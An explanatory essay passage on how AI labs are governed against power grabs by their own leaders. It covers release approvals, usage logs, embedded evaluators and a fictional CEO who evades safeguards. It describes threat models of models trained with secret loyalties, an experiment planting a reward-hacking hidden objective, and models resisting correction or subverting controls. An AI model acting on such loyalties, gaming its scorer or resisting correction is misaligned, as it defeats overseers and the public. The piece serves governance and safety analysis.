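State AI laws would also still apply after a move, because they cover companies that do business in the state. But neither of the two best-known laws limits who may own or control a lab. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance practices, and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act likewise deals with safety plans and incident reports. In Congress, the prominent 2026 proposal that would directly change who votes at AI companies is Bernie Sanders's bill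 for a 50% public stake in them.

A state that tried to cap one person's votes at a company incorporated elsewhere would probably face a lawsuit, because courts normally leave voting rights to the state of incorporation. It would have a stronger legal position if it regulated how a lab operates its models, for instance by requiring several named people to approve a release.

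## Rules on who may command the models

Charters, trusts and courts restrain an AI lab through the people who run it, but its models follow instructions from anyone whose credentials the company's systems accept. Mara Lind, the fictional chief executive of Halden AI, could therefore put several thousand copies of a model to work while owning only 3% of the shares. A lab's internal rules determine who can command its models this way, who can change their training, and who would notice if someone did either.

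Lapses in these rules have already affected what a public chatbot tells its users. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. Two months later, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive topics. xAI then instructed it not to base its answers on Musk's beliefs.

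### How AI could replace the people a leader needs

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within about three hours, partly because the soldiers sent there were reluctant to use force. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), writing for the research group Forethought, argue that if advanced AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, without persuading many others to help.

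They identify three risk factors:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a lab could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its users. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning.

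A head of state is best placed to exploit the first, and the head of an AI lab the other two.

Davidson and colleagues want labs to forbid models to help with coups, both in published guidelines for model behaviour and in government contracts, and to test whether the models obey. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties, security that works even against a lab's own senior staff, and disclosure of what the models can do and how the lab uses its computers. Finally, they want labs to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access to them.

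Competition between labs makes exclusive access less worrying, because nobody has a monopoly if rival models are nearly as good. But a lab's best internal model may be well ahead of anything its overseers can use, and if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow. A rival's equally good model also wouldn't help an army that had already bought a model with a secret loyalty.

A more serious objection is that having a brilliant model isn't enough to control a country, because somebody still has to command armed force and millions of people have to comply. But governments may hand military and administrative work to AI systems, which would give whoever secretly controlled those systems the force they lacked. Governments can still refuse to do this. For now, a lab's chief executive is more likely to be able to spy on opponents, sabotage a rival or manipulate a market, none of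 which requires an army. The same safeguards would help against those abuses.

Some researchers think AI systems that escape human control are a bigger danger than people who use AI to seize power, but the two risks are connected. Anyone seizing power this way would have to trust the AI with a great deal while excluding the people who might have checked it, and a model with aims of its own could exploit that.

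Sharing powerful capabilities more widely could also help criminals and spies. Labs can limit that risk by sharing them with vetted overseers instead of the public, but someone then has to choose those overseers.

### Who approves a release or a large internal project

All four labs in the table have published frameworks for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. Stokel-Walker described OpenAI's release rule as it stood in November 2026. The other entries come from frameworks published in 2025, and later revisions may differ.

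| Company | Who approves a release | Rules on internal use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, though a foundation committee can halt it | The 2025 framework covers internal agents that are a big advance in capability |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards cover staff as well as customers |
| Google DeepMind | Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council | Extra review of large internal use once a model could greatly speed up AI research |
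| Meta | A leadership team, after specialists review the risks | Only a small group may use a model judged too dangerous to release |

Anthropic's rule appears to require two people to agree, but in 2025 its Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders. Under that year's version of the policy, the board approved changes to the framework after consulting the trust, but did not have to approve each model.

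Under all four frameworks, staff assess what a model could do in the wrong hands, but nobody has to review the chief executive's reasons for using it. If Halden had already cleared its newest model for internal use, Lind's private project would need no further approval.

Meta's rule keeps a dangerous model within a small team, which makes theft and accidents less likely but gives that team the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. The team should therefore include people who don't answer to the executive in charge.

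California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain, in a published framework, how they review catastrophic risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The companies write these summaries themselves, and the summaries aren't public.

### Who decided to delay Anthropic's next model?

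On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its weights.

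*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei wrote "We recently decided" without naming a person or body, and added that no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can't tell whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust was involved in the decision, or how closely.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to prove that somebody has used or tested a stop, and to give a date, a number that others can measure and the name of the person who was responsible for the decision. Anthropic provided most of this, but not the name.

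The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay doesn't show that anyone could have imposed it on him. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. If the people who want to train the model also judge that progress, they can end the delay whenever they like.

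Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can help to build its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, whoever adopted the 14-day rule can presumably shorten it. The trustees could reasonably ask for advance notice of any change.

### Second approvals, records and audits

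In May 2025 Anthropic announced that nobody could access certain model weights without a second person's authorisation. But the rule was meant to prevent theft, and Anthropic's security standard at the time explicitly did not cover sophisticated insiders, who would surely include a chief executive with a few cooperative engineers. No frontier lab is known to require independent approval when its chief executive wants to use a model in an unusual way.

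The value of a second approval depends on who chooses the approvers. Suppose 50 engineers are qualified to approve a job and five of them would agree to an improper one. If the company draws two at random, the chance that both would agree is (5 × 4) / (50 × 49), or less than 1%. If the chief executive picks them and knows who would agree, the chance is close to 100%.

Records also make secret projects harder to hide. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary without the objectors' names. This would protect a junior engineer who objected better than a fully public record would, but only if the chief executive couldn't see the names either.

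Labs need automatic logs of who used which model and how much computing power, in addition to a written record of decisions, because some orders may never be written down. The system should immediately copy these logs to someone outside the chief executive's control. No frontier lab is known to have promised logs that its executives can't alter.

Overseers also need strong models of their own. Without them, a director can't review the output of several thousand AI agents, and may lose an argument to an executive who has help from an unreleased model. OpenAI's foundation can demand models from the company under its agreement with California, which is the closest any lab comes to a right of equal access. The foundation is not publicly known to have used that right.

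Audits for hidden loyalties are at an earlier stage. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

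That result is encouraging for auditors with deep access but discouraging for everyone else. It also involves only one planted flaw, and the people who planted it weren't a chief executive's best engineers trying to hide it. No outside group is publicly known to have audited a frontier lab's models for loyalty to the lab's leaders.

### Teaching models to refuse their maker

A lab can also train its models to refuse to help with a seizure of power. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

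OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, has a broader rule against using them to undermine human autonomy or civic participation, but it is less explicit about attempts by OpenAI's own leaders to do this. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have published a rule that applies to itself.

These rules could restore some of the check that employees provide when they can refuse orders, which AI would otherwise remove. If thousands of copies of a model replace employees, the copies' refusal could matter as much as the employees' refusal once did. But every copy has the same training, so a trick that persuades one will probably persuade them all, whereas a thousand employees would disagree with one another.

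A model's refusal also lasts only until somebody retrains it. Microsoft's AI division published a draft code in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for a machine but point out that somebody still has to decide when to use the off switch. A model that accepts every correction will also accept one from a chief executive who wants to remove its ethical limits. Allowing models to resist would be worse, because people could not fix a dangerous one.

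The solution is to make it difficult for one person to retrain the models alone. Davidson and colleagues recommend that the AI systems used in research refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into another model. An executive would then need human engineers to insert one, and some of them might object.

Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models but not every specialised one. A rule meant to restrain a lab's leaders should cover private and experimental models first, since those are the ones the leaders would use. Outsiders have tested how Claude behaves in many situations, but nobody is known to have independently checked whether every model used inside Anthropic would refuse an improper order from its chief executive.

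### Employees who report

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report danger or lawbreaking. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them.

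Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors every quarter. If a complaint accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the quarterly report on it must not go to that person, which is one of the few rules anywhere written in case the danger comes from a developer's own leaders.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits these protections. It includes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from events such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A chief executive secretly using a model to gather compromising material on officials might not meet that definition. An engineer who runs the company's computers might fall outside the protected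 group, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime to the authorities. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist.

Labs could extend the protection by contract to all staff and to any suspected abuse of a model by a senior executive. Staff who own shares worth millions will also speak more freely if no executive can take those shares away. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees' vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after they became public.

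### Evaluators placed inside the labs

Outside evaluators traditionally tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses a lot, because some of the most serious risks arise while a lab uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise that they are being tested.

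In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they could check whether it kept its safety promises and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work.

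METR sent six people to Anthropic, where they have company equipment and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A good agreement would let METR say publicly when a redaction had weakened a conclusion.

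OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has six people there for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group will study whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work.

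Apollo soon used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that other researchers thought the pilot might be unable to reach a definite finding. Safety researchers had already told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

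Apollo and Transluce look for misbehaviour by models. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are more likely to hear about an improper order from an executive, because Anthropic expects them to follow decisions about how it builds and uses models and to talk directly to employees. But there are only six of them in a company of thousands, so they will mostly find what somebody points them to.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff, has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its people and lab employees, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The lack of authority is the most serious problem, because replacing METR with an evaluator that has fewer ties to the labs would not fix it.

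Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Yet *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. One solution would be a levy on all large labs, paid into a fund that none of them controls.

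Evaluators make a lab easier to observe but can't make it change what it does. Under the definition of accountability that Rost (2026) uses in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, somebody must be able to see what a powerful party does, and a competent body must be able to demand reasons and impose consequences. Embedded evaluators provide the visibility and perhaps some of the power to demand reasons. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and considered the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in design.

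### A chief executive orders an exception

Suppose Lind now holds 60% of Halden's votes. She tells three engineers to copy the newest model, train away its refusals, give access only to her, and keep the work out of the logs. Halden has adopted all the safeguards above, but only as company policy.

| Safeguard | Can Lind get past it alone? | What would stop her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by a second person | Yes, by appointing a willing one | The charter lets an outside trust choose the approver |
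| Usage logs | Yes, if people she can dismiss run them | An outside firm receives a live copy |
| The model's refusals | Yes, by having engineers retrain it | Retraining needs the independent approver's consent |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, by ending or narrowing their contract | A law or an agreement with a state guarantees access |
| The board's consent | Yes, once she has replaced the directors who object | Somebody else elects most of the board |
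| SB 53's protection for staff | No, though she could break the law | Already in force, but it covers only some staff |

Lind may never have to repeal the rules, because she can call the project confidential, describe it as a security test and sign an exception to the policy herself. The rules would stay on Halden's website while she ignored them. Her engineers are a bigger obstacle than the rules, but she needs only three of them to cooperate.

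Moving the rules into the charter would help only if an outside trust or the holder of a golden share could veto Lind's amendments. Even then, the charter would only give its defenders a right to go to court, which might take weeks, while the copying could take hours.

The legal rule therefore needs technical enforcement. Halden's systems should block weight exports and large training jobs unless the independent approver authorizes them with a cryptographic key. The charter would protect the approver from dismissal, and the key would let the approver stop an order on the day it was given. Lind could still try to build a way around the system, but she would need more engineers, more time and an explanation for their work.

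If Halden rents its computers, the cloud provider could hold the second key, since it already controls the machines and could refuse unusual jobs that lacked both approvals. But Amazon and Google provide computing to Anthropic while owning large stakes in it and developing rival models, so a provider's veto might move the power to another company's chief executive. An independent key holder with no commercial interest would be safer.

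A simpler protection for evaluators would be a contract requiring them to announce within a day if Halden cut off their access, whatever reason it gave. Lind could still expel them, but not secretly, and employees, customers and regulators would know to ask questions.

Requiring two people to approve a shutdown could be dangerous in an emergency, such as when a model is attacking other systems. One authorised person should therefore be able to stop a job, but restarting it, exporting weights or removing a safeguard should require two. Emergency exceptions should expire after about a day unless an independent approver renews them.
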